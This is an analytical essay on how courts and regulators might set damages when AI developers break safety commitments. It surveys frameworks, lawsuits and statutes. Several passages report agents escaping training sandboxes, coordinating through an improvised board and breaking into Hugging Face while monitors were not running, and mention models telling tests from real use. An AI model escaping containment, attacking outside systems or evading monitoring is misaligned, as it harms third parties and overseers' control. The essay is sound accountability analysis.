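# Damages for Breached AI Safety Commitments When the Developer's Costs Are Private

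## What a safety commitment is and what only the developer knows

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public promises about safety, such as testing a model before selling access to it, keeping it off the internet during training, or reporting on its dangers every few months. When a company breaks such a promise and people outside the company suffer a loss, a court, an arbitrator or a regulator may have to decide how much the company owes them in damages. Only the company knows what keeping its promise would have cost, and even it may have only an estimate, whereas a judge in a dispute over a late shipment of steel can look up the market price.

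A safety commitment is a developer's statement that it will take, or refrain from, a stated action to limit harm from its AI systems. The developer breaches the commitment if it fails to do what it stated. Developers usually gather the main commitments for their most capable models in a public safety framework. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to match the new rules in California and the European Union.

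### What developers promise

Some promises concern what goes on inside the developer's own computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lists new rules for training. Automated monitors must watch every reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and every evaluation in which a model at or above the level of OpenAI's Sol uses tools. When the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In November, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it believes the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet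 access. This is a statement of belief about good practice, and it is unclear how firmly it binds OpenAI next year. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the block will last until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate, so the company decides when the promise ends.

Other commitments apply at release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, commits the company to hold back any model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether to deploy. The commitment depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted, and the people who interpret it work for the company that made the promise.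 Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the revision overall but wrote on X that it quietly reduced the company's commitments, because OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a special purpose). Once a developer drops a test from its framework, skipping that test does not breach the framework.

Promises to publish are the easiest to state precisely. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company will publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication, the safeguards in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic may redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. If the redactions in a report on its most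 capable models would prevent readers from judging the conclusions, it must bring in an outside reviewer.

Commitments vary widely in strength, sometimes within one document. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned improvements, as "not hard commitments", and says it cannot commit alone to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It says it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, if it has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning training run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

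Developers can also change their commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the work on Anthropic's new version, points out that the company could always revise the policy, including its key commitments, and holds Anthropic responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, on balance favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company will not follow in practice. An assessment of damages should start from the exact wording in force on the day of the alleged breach. A missed Risk Report is a breach, but a missed roadmap goal probably is not, so long as Anthropic reports the miss.

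### What outsiders cannot see

Private information means facts that one party knows but the other party and the court cannot observe. A developer may have private information about what a commitment costs, how much money and effort it put in, and whether it kept the commitment. These are easy to confuse, and a court needs different evidence for each.

Compliance cost is what keeping the commitment costs the developer, including delay and lost sales. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, break it into parts in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A careful developer spends on data, testing and research, and may lose the advantage of being first to market. Its product may perform worse, as a self-driving car does under a speed limit, and it gives up the revenue from systems it decides not to build. OpenAI gave a rare account of such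 costs in a post of August 2026. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute (the computing power used to run models). It also paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

Even so, an outsider cannot turn this into dollars. OpenAI gave the percentage but not the bill it applies to, and added that the figure varies substantially between workloads. The cost of the pause is even harder to estimate because it depends on what competitors did in the meantime. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may bring no advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. So a two-week delay might cost a great deal or almost nothing. The developer also has reason to overstate the cost if it is accused of carelessness, to make the missing precaution look unreasonable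 to demand, and to understate it if it must hand over what it saved.

Compliance cost is what it would take to meet a commitment properly, while investment is what the developer actually puts in. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and listed where it had fallen short, on a page it still maintains (Anthropic 2026). Some of its dangerous-capability tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show the most it can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. An outsider who knew only that the tests had taken place could not have known how hard the testers had tried. Economists use the term hidden information when only one side knows a fact, such as its costs, and hidden action when only one side knows what it did, such as how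 much it invested.

The developer may also be the only one who knows whether it kept its word. On the same list, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, which outsiders probably could not have found out on their own. Under the current policy, employees can report suspected violations, and the board receives an update every quarter. When Anthropic confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only procedure. GovAI notes that the Roadmap and the Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

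How easily outsiders can detect a breach depends on the commitment. If a developer promises a Risk Report every six months, anyone can see when one is missing. If it promises to test a model before release, outsiders see only the release and whatever the developer publishes about the test. Breaches of containment are the hardest to detect. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and Business Standard's account of the incident relies on OpenAI's own disclosure.

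### The kinds of payment

The law has several ways of measuring what a party in breach should pay, and they can produce very different amounts. Suppose a bank rents a model, and the developer promises in the contract to monitor every session. The developer switches the monitors off for a month and saves $3m. During that month, an agent running on the model wipes records that cost the bank $8m to restore. The monitors would have prevented this. The bank also loses a client who had insisted on monitored systems and would have brought in $1m of profit.

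Compensatory damages are a payment equal to the victim's loss. If the records had belonged to a stranger with no contract, the stranger could claim the $8m. Expectation damages put the promisee, the party that received the promise, in the position it would have been in if the promise had been kept. With the monitors on, the bank would have had its records and its client, so its expectation damages are $9m. Liquidated damages are a sum for breach that the parties fix in the contract. If they had agreed on $5m for any unmonitored month, the bank would receive $5m, and nobody would need to add up its losses.

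Disgorgement requires the developer to give up what it gained by the breach, here $3m, regardless of the bank's loss. That gain is the compliance cost the developer avoided, which outsiders cannot see. A civil penalty is a fine that goes to the state rather than the bank and does not depend on any victim's loss.

Whether a developer owes anything depends on the standard of liability. Under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. A developer that runs every monitor it promised and still fails to stop a destructive agent pays under strict liability but probably not under negligence. Contract claims in common-law countries mostly follow the strict pattern, since failing to do what one promised is normally enough for liability. To decide which precautions were reasonable in a negligence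 case, a judge needs some idea of what they would have cost, which isn't necessary under strict liability.

### Two aims that can pull apart

Damages compensate the victim and give the developer a reason to spend on safety where the spending is worthwhile. Askell and colleagues explain why developers need this incentive. A company tends to spend too little on preventing harm when it doesn't bear the cost of that harm through lost sales, lost reputation, fines or lawsuits. The problem is worst when the harm falls on people who are not its customers and cannot punish it by buying elsewhere. Their example is a faulty car brake, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Ordering the manufacturer to pay for a pedestrian's injuries makes it bear that cost.

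A single payment often both compensates victims and gives the developer enough reason to be careful, but in many cases it cannot do both. Suppose victims can trace only one harmful breach in four to the developer. Paying each successful claimant exactly its loss compensates that claimant in full, but the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it does. Correcting this would take a damages multiplier (a factor that raises damages to offset the chance that nobody traces the breach) of four, and each successful claimant would then collect four times its loss. An insured victim may already have its money back before the trial, while the developer still needs a reason to be careful. A developer that skips a promised test and happens to injure nobody has no one to compensate, although it ran the same risk as a developer whose model did damage. When a developer is judgment-proof,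 meaning unable to pay the full damages owed, a public fund could compensate the victims in full and leave the developer's incentive as weak as before.

Spending $1bn to prevent a $1m loss is not worthwhile. Damages that are too high can lead developers to take wasteful precautions or keep a useful model off the market. Since most commitments are still voluntary, developers might also respond by promising less.

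### A worked example

The following case is invented and uses round numbers. A developer has promised to run a safeguard for one year. Without the safeguard, there is a 30% chance that the developer's system causes a loss of $100m to outsiders during that year. With the safeguard, the chance is 10%. Only the developer knows what the safeguard costs. Everyone else knows only that it is between $0 and $50m, with every figure in that range equally likely.

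The expected loss, which is the size of the loss times its probability, is 0.30 × $100m = $30m without the safeguard and 0.10 × $100m = $10m with it. The safeguard therefore prevents $20m of expected loss a year. Call its cost *c*, in millions of dollars. Keeping the commitment costs society *c* + 10 in total, and breaking it costs 30. Keeping it is worthwhile when

*c* + 10 ≤ 30, that is, when *c* ≤ 20.

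If the safeguard costs $12m, the total is $22m, which is $8m less than without it. If it costs $35m, the total is $45m, and society would be $15m better off without it. Economists call a breach in the second case efficient. Many people will find that hard to accept when the losses fall on strangers who never agreed to the risk, which is a good reason to ask whether those strangers are at least compensated.

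This example makes several simplifying assumptions. The developer cares only about money. Askell and colleagues also treat companies this way, as a worst case they do not find plausible. The safeguard is either fully in place or absent. The developer's cost counts as society's cost, although a customer who leaves for a competitor is a loss to one firm and a gain to another. The most generous assumption is that everyone knows the 30% and 10% probabilities. Even experts dispute real probabilities of this kind, and Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

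We can calculate how much is lost when only the developer knows *c*. A regulator who knew only the range and had to choose one rule for every case would not use the safeguard, because its average cost of $25m exceeds its $20m benefit. The expected total would be $30m, against $25m + $10m = $35m if the safeguard were compulsory. Someone who could see *c* would do better than either rule by using the safeguard only when it costs $20m or less, which has a probability of 20/50, or 40%. In those cases it costs $10m on average and leaves $10m of expected loss, for a total of $20m. In the other 60% the total is $30m. The expected total is therefore 0.4 × $20m + 0.6 × $30m = $26m, which is $4m less than under the regulator's better rule.

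Having the decision follow the true cost is worth $4m a year, the difference between $30m and $26m. The developer already knows that cost, so a damages rule can capture the $4m without anyone else learning it, provided that the rule leads the developer to choose well. Whether it does depends on the cut-off cost, the highest compliance cost at which a developer still keeps the commitment under a given rule. In this example, the cut-off should be $20m.

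## Finding a legal basis for the claim

A damages rule can influence a developer's choice only if someone has the right to sue under it. Breaking a public promise does not by itself entitle members of the public to compensation. A claimant must fit the breach into a type of claim that courts recognise, and these differ in who may sue, what they must prove and what they can recover. Some of the laws that bind developers most directly provide no compensation for victims. An attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in July 2026 shows how much each type of claim would help a real victim.

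### The attack on Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training and testing models in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by critics of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, gives a chronology based largely on OpenAI's disclosures. Models found a way out to the internet about two months before the attack. From 12 May, agents working on separate tasks left messages for one another on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing the models' hacking ability on 7 July.

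The agents then got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the weekend-long attack. They ran code on the company's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

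It is unclear whether OpenAI has paid anyone for the damage. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the company as saying it has since published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. The company does not mention compensation, though the companies could have settled privately.

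### Contract

A customer or a government department that buys access to a model can sue for breach of contract. It must show that the safety commitment was a term of the contract, that the developer broke it, and that the breach caused a loss of a kind that both sides could have foreseen when they signed. It does not have to show that the developer was careless. If it wins, it gets expectation damages, which came to $9m in the earlier example of the bank and the unmonitored month.

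The hardest step is usually showing that the commitment was a term of the contract. A developer publishes its safety framework on its website, while the customer signs a separate document, often with a clause limiting the agreement to that document. Standard terms also commonly cap the developer's liability, for instance at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A large buyer, unlike a monthly subscriber, can negotiate around both problems, including by writing the framework into the contract as it stood on a given date so that later revisions don't weaken the promise.

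Strangers such as Hugging Face have no contract to rely on, unless a public promise can be an offer to the whole world. English courts have accepted this at least once, in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893). The seller of a supposed influenza remedy had advertised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still fell ill, and the Court of Appeal made the seller pay. But that advertisement named a sum and something specific the reader had to do to claim it. Publishers of safety frameworks don't ask readers to do anything, and they reserve the right to change the frameworks. A court would probably treat most of them as statements of policy.

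### Misrepresentation, unfair competition and nuisance

Anyone who lost money by relying on a developer's false statement may be able to recover the loss by suing for misrepresentation. The claimant must show that the developer knew the statement was false or was careless about whether it was true. A developer that says it monitors every test, when it doesn't, has made a false statement. But if it promises to monitor every test next year and then doesn't, the promise was false when made only if the developer never intended to keep it. Many public safety documents contain both kinds of statement, and a claimant should look for the ones about current practice.

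Reliance is also an obstacle for claimants who are not the developer's customers. A bank that chose a model because of its advertised safeguards can say that it relied on them. Hugging Face would have to argue that it skipped some security precaution because it trusted OpenAI's account of its testing, which is hard to believe of a company that hosts other people's software.

Public authorities can avoid both difficulties. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's Attorney General can enforce it by showing that statements were likely to deceive the public, without identifying anyone who relied on them. He sued OpenAI under this law in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names OpenAI Foundation,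 OpenAI Group PBC (the public benefit corporation that runs the business) and up to 100 unidentified defendants.

The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing real damage. It says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that the safeguards could not contain its models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that this figure comes from OpenAI's own reporting and does not mean 80 confirmed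 cyberattacks. The state pleads all of these allegations "based on information and belief", and no court has tested them.

California wants injunctions, civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement of its profits from the alleged misconduct. The injunctions would make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends heavily on what a court counts as one violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and a million misled users would raise the maximum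 to $2.5bn, though judges have wide discretion to set a lower amount.

None of this would necessarily reach Hugging Face. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a company to give back what it took, but OpenAI did not take the money Hugging Face spent repairing its systems. Penalties go to public funds. Since 2004, a private claimant can sue under the same law only if it has lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and it can win only an injunction and the return of what it handed over. A misled subscriber, for example, might get back a subscription fee. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the California Supreme Court confirmed that the law does not provide damages, or disgorgement of profits that the defendant never took from the claimant.

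The state's other ground is public nuisance, a claim against conduct that interferes with a right shared by the whole community, such as safe use of a road. This claim depends less on the promises. The state has to show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to stop or clean up the nuisance and can be expensive. In a California case over lead paint, a trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15bn into a clean-up fund. An appeal court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305m in 2019. An attack that has ended leaves less to abate than lead paint that is still on walls, so the state has to persuade the court that the danger continues. A private party can sue for public nuisance if it suffered a special injury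 beyond that of the general public, which Hugging Face could plausibly claim.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports both the company's earlier description of the attack as a "warning shot" and the state's claim that it was entirely foreseeable.

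Florida sued before California did, filing on 1 June over ChatGPT against five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Florida asks for up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction, disgorgement and damages. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the state also asks the court to declare that OpenAI breached a duty of care to Florida consumers. The Florida Attorney General pleads OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else on information and belief.

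By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, by the Associated Press's count. Most of the alleged harm in those cases comes from conversations, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of violence, so they test different promises from the ones about sandboxes. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. A few days before California filed, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. According to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, they argued that the companies cannot adequately control the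 systems they build and asked for a halt to further AI development, which would not by itself compensate anyone.

Suits filed between June and November 2026 are unlikely to have reached a final judgment by December, and International Business Times UK reported that no court had yet ruled on California's claims. In an older case about corporate promises, Marc Kasky, a campaigner who had suffered no loss himself, sued Nike under the Unfair Competition Law over its public statements about conditions in its Asian factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, holding that a company's statements about its own operations could count as commercial speech, which the state may regulate for truthfulness. Nike settled the next year, before a final judgment, for $1.5m, which went to a workplace-monitoring organisation. The 2004 change to the law would now stop someone in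 Kasky's position from suing.

### Statutes that bind a developer to its framework

Some newer laws penalise developers for not following their safety frameworks, whether or not a framework counts as a promise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. These are developers that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500m. The state can penalise them for breaking the framework, for failing to publish or report what the Act requires, or for making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators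 added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m before the bill passed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, follows the same pattern and applies from January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover how the developer sets danger thresholds, decides whether to deploy a model, and manages the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The amendment cut the penalties to a tenth of those in the original Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

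The European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties on providers of general-purpose models, and Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes those duties, withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider any voluntary commitments the provider made in an approved code of practice. Under Article 93, it can also accept a provider's offer to reduce a systemic risk and make that offer binding.

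| Law | Who enforces it | Highest penalty | Claim for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State Attorney General | $1m per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | State Attorney General | $1m for a first violation, $3m for each later one | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | None |

The last column matters most to someone setting compensation. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide for insurers, describes enforcement by the state attorney general in New York too, and Mondaq reported that only the attorney general could enforce the RAISE Act before its amendment. Article 101 provides for fines and leaves compensation to national law. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers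 and lets them sue if the company retaliates, but none of the three laws compensates an outsider whose systems a model has wrecked.

The maximum penalties also differ widely. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20bn, the 3% ceiling is €600m, while California's is $1m for a single violation. In the worked example, a developer that considered only the safeguard's cost and a $1m penalty it was sure to face would keep its commitment if the safeguard cost $1m or less, but the cut-off should be $20m.

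A watchdog has already tried to show that OpenAI has broken SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for the new rules, commits it to rate each new model from one to three in four risk categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a broader Midas Project analysis, published in September, found no such ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed those models under its separate Preparedness Framework, which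 the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

Missing ratings, like a missing Risk Report, are easy for anyone to spot. If the Attorney General agreed and counted one violation per release, the maximum would be $3m. If he counted each missing rating, three releases with four missing ratings each would make 12 violations, and the maximum would be $12m. The Midas Project cannot collect either sum.

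OpenAI's use of two frameworks raises a harder problem. Not For Private Gain argues that the Frontier Governance Framework is a weakened version of the Preparedness Framework. Under the older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with outside parties on evaluations, stops developing a model that reaches critical capability, and applies the framework to models it uses only internally. Under the newer framework, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, and most of the commitments concern models it releases. If SB 53 binds OpenAI only to the newer framework, a developer can keep its stronger promises out of the law's reach by publishing a second, weaker one. OpenAI says the newer framework explains how its practices meet specific regulatory requirements, and calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation.

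A prosecutor could answer that the label on the document is irrelevant. New York's Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and California's definition is substantially the same. The Preparedness Framework easily fits that description. But the framework in both Acts is one that the developer publishes in order to comply, and a court may hesitate to penalise a company for a document it wrote before the law existed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", provided that companies then follow them.

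The reporting duties also have gaps. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Under New York's law, whose text closely matches SB 53, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm is reportable if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its monitoring, but only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack that copied code and stole credentials falls well below the first two thresholds, and whether it meets the third is debatable.

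### Negligence

Victims who have no contract with the developer would most naturally sue for negligence. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law protects against. If they succeed, they recover compensatory damages. A broken safety commitment can help prove the lack of reasonable care, because courts in California and elsewhere admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care required.

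Courts have good reasons to give that evidence weight. A developer that promises to monitor every test shows that it recognised the danger and thought the precaution practicable, which a victim would otherwise struggle to prove without seeing the developer's records. The promise is also some evidence about cost, since a company is unlikely to promise a precaution it believes to be ruinously expensive. But a careful company may promise more than ordinary care demands. If every shortfall counted as carelessness, that company would do better to promise less, and a competitor that had promised nothing would be safer in court. For this reason, courts generally treat a breach of internal rules as relevant but not conclusive. SB 53 might help a victim more, since breaking a safety statute can raise a presumption of negligence in California, but that depends on whether the legislature meant the statute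 to prevent the kind of injury that occurred.

The practice of other companies is also evidence. OpenAI has replied that every major lab faces the same challenge, which in a negligence case would become an argument that it was no worse than its peers. *Not For Private Gain* gives this some support, noting that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An American appeal court rejected such an argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry may lag behind in adopting an available precaution. A victim can therefore use industry standards against a developer that falls below them, but meeting those standards does not necessarily protect the developer.

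Recent legislation may slightly strengthen victims' claims. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) finds that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks. New York's bill contains the same finding. Neither creates a duty that a victim can enforce, but both make it harder to argue that a developer of powerful models owes the public no care.

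The type of loss may matter more than the breach. American courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to the claimant's person or property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. If the $100m loss in the worked example were wrecked equipment, its owners could claim all of it, but if it were sales that shops lost while a payment system was down, the shops might recover nothing. Hugging Face's losses are harder to classify because courts have not settled whether copied code and compromised credentials amount to property damage.

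A company in Hugging Face's position would also consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, which lets victims of unauthorised access sue for compensation. The Act targets people who gain access intentionally and expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. A claimant would have to persuade a court either that OpenAI's staff had that intent or that the agents' intent counts as the company's.

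Private claimants tend to plead several of these theories together. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed by an individual in San Francisco, combines product liability, negligence and the Unfair Competition Law with a claim for negligent undertaking. Negligent undertaking suits safety commitments well because someone who takes on a task that protects others must perform it with reasonable care, and may be liable to those others if the failure increased the danger or if they relied on the task being done. It traditionally covers physical harm, so it would suit a person injured by a system whose promised monitor was switched off better than a company seeking the cost of lost data.

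### Agreements with a public authority

A government can also turn safety promises into a binding agreement. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, California's Attorney General agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) allows a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit to require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the board of the business must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

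The agreement is between the Attorney General, acting for the people of California, and OpenAI's nonprofit and its subsidiaries. Either side can take a dispute to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement sets no penalty or sum for breach, and the state would have trouble proving damages because it is hard to say what California loses when a committee lacks the authority OpenAI promised it would have. An order to perform is the more realistic remedy. The Attorney General's promise not to object also depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that he was free to challenge the restructuring under his powers over charities, though a court would be reluctant to undo such a large transaction.

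Some of the commitments are easy to enforce because anyone can check them. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the committee's chair must sit only on the nonprofit's board, and Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not named one after ten months. Others are nearly impossible to breach, such as the promise to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others. The promise to give the committee authority falls between these, because OpenAI could keep it even if the committee never used that authority. Zico Kolter, the chair, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally asked for two model releases to be delayed. It is not public whether the committee knew about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

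The victims of that attack cannot enforce the agreement because it applies only to its parties, and American courts are reluctant to let members of the public sue on a government's contract. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had taken federal money to train and employ residents of a poor part of Los Angeles, and the residents sued when the jobs did not appear. The California Supreme Court held that the residents benefited only incidentally from the contracts and had no claim. The Attorney General brought the November suit under the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute.

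AI companies signed a further set of safety promises at the White House in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so neither the government nor a victim could sue a company merely for ignoring it. A claimant suing on another legal basis could still use it as evidence that a signatory misdescribed its own conduct, or that the industry had recognised a precaution the signatory failed to take.

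## Proving breach and causation when the developer holds the records

A right to sue is of little use to a claimant who cannot prove the case, and in these disputes the developer holds most of the evidence. The claimant normally has to establish, as more likely true than not, what the developer had promised on the day in question, that the developer failed to do it, and that this failure caused the claimant's loss. The wording of the promise is usually public, and the claimant knows what it lost, but nearly everything that would show the breach and its link to the loss happened on the developer's computers.

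### Which records would prove the case

Logs are the most direct evidence of breach. In the earlier example of the bank whose records an agent wiped, they would show whether the monitors were running and what the agent did. Evaluation results show how much the developer knew about a danger and, if the testers noted their methods, how hard they looked for it. Budgets show how much staff and computing power the developer gave to security. Internal sign-offs (the minutes, messages and approval forms behind a decision) show who knew of a gap and went ahead anyway. The June advice that OpenAI need not stop its evaluation is a record of this kind.

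Causation is harder to prove than breach, because the claimant has to show what would have happened if the developer had kept its promise. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives a negligence example in which a model's bad advice injures someone after its developer skipped some safety testing. The victim must prove both that the developer should have tested more and that more testing would have prevented the injury, for instance because the developer would have seen the fault and held the model back.

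In the worked example, the chance of a loss is 30% without the safeguard and 10% with it. If a loss occurs after the developer has dropped the safeguard, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented it is 20/30, or about 67%, so the claimant wins. If the safeguard would only have cut the risk to 20%, that chance is 10/30, or about 33%, and every claim would fail even though the breach had caused a third of the losses. This fraction is the causal share, the part of the probability of harm that the breach added, and it also matters when a court sets damages. In a real case, the best evidence for these percentages is usually the developer's test results.

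### How much the public can see

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and marking AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses from public evidence whether the 16 companies kept their commitments.

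Researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if material it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

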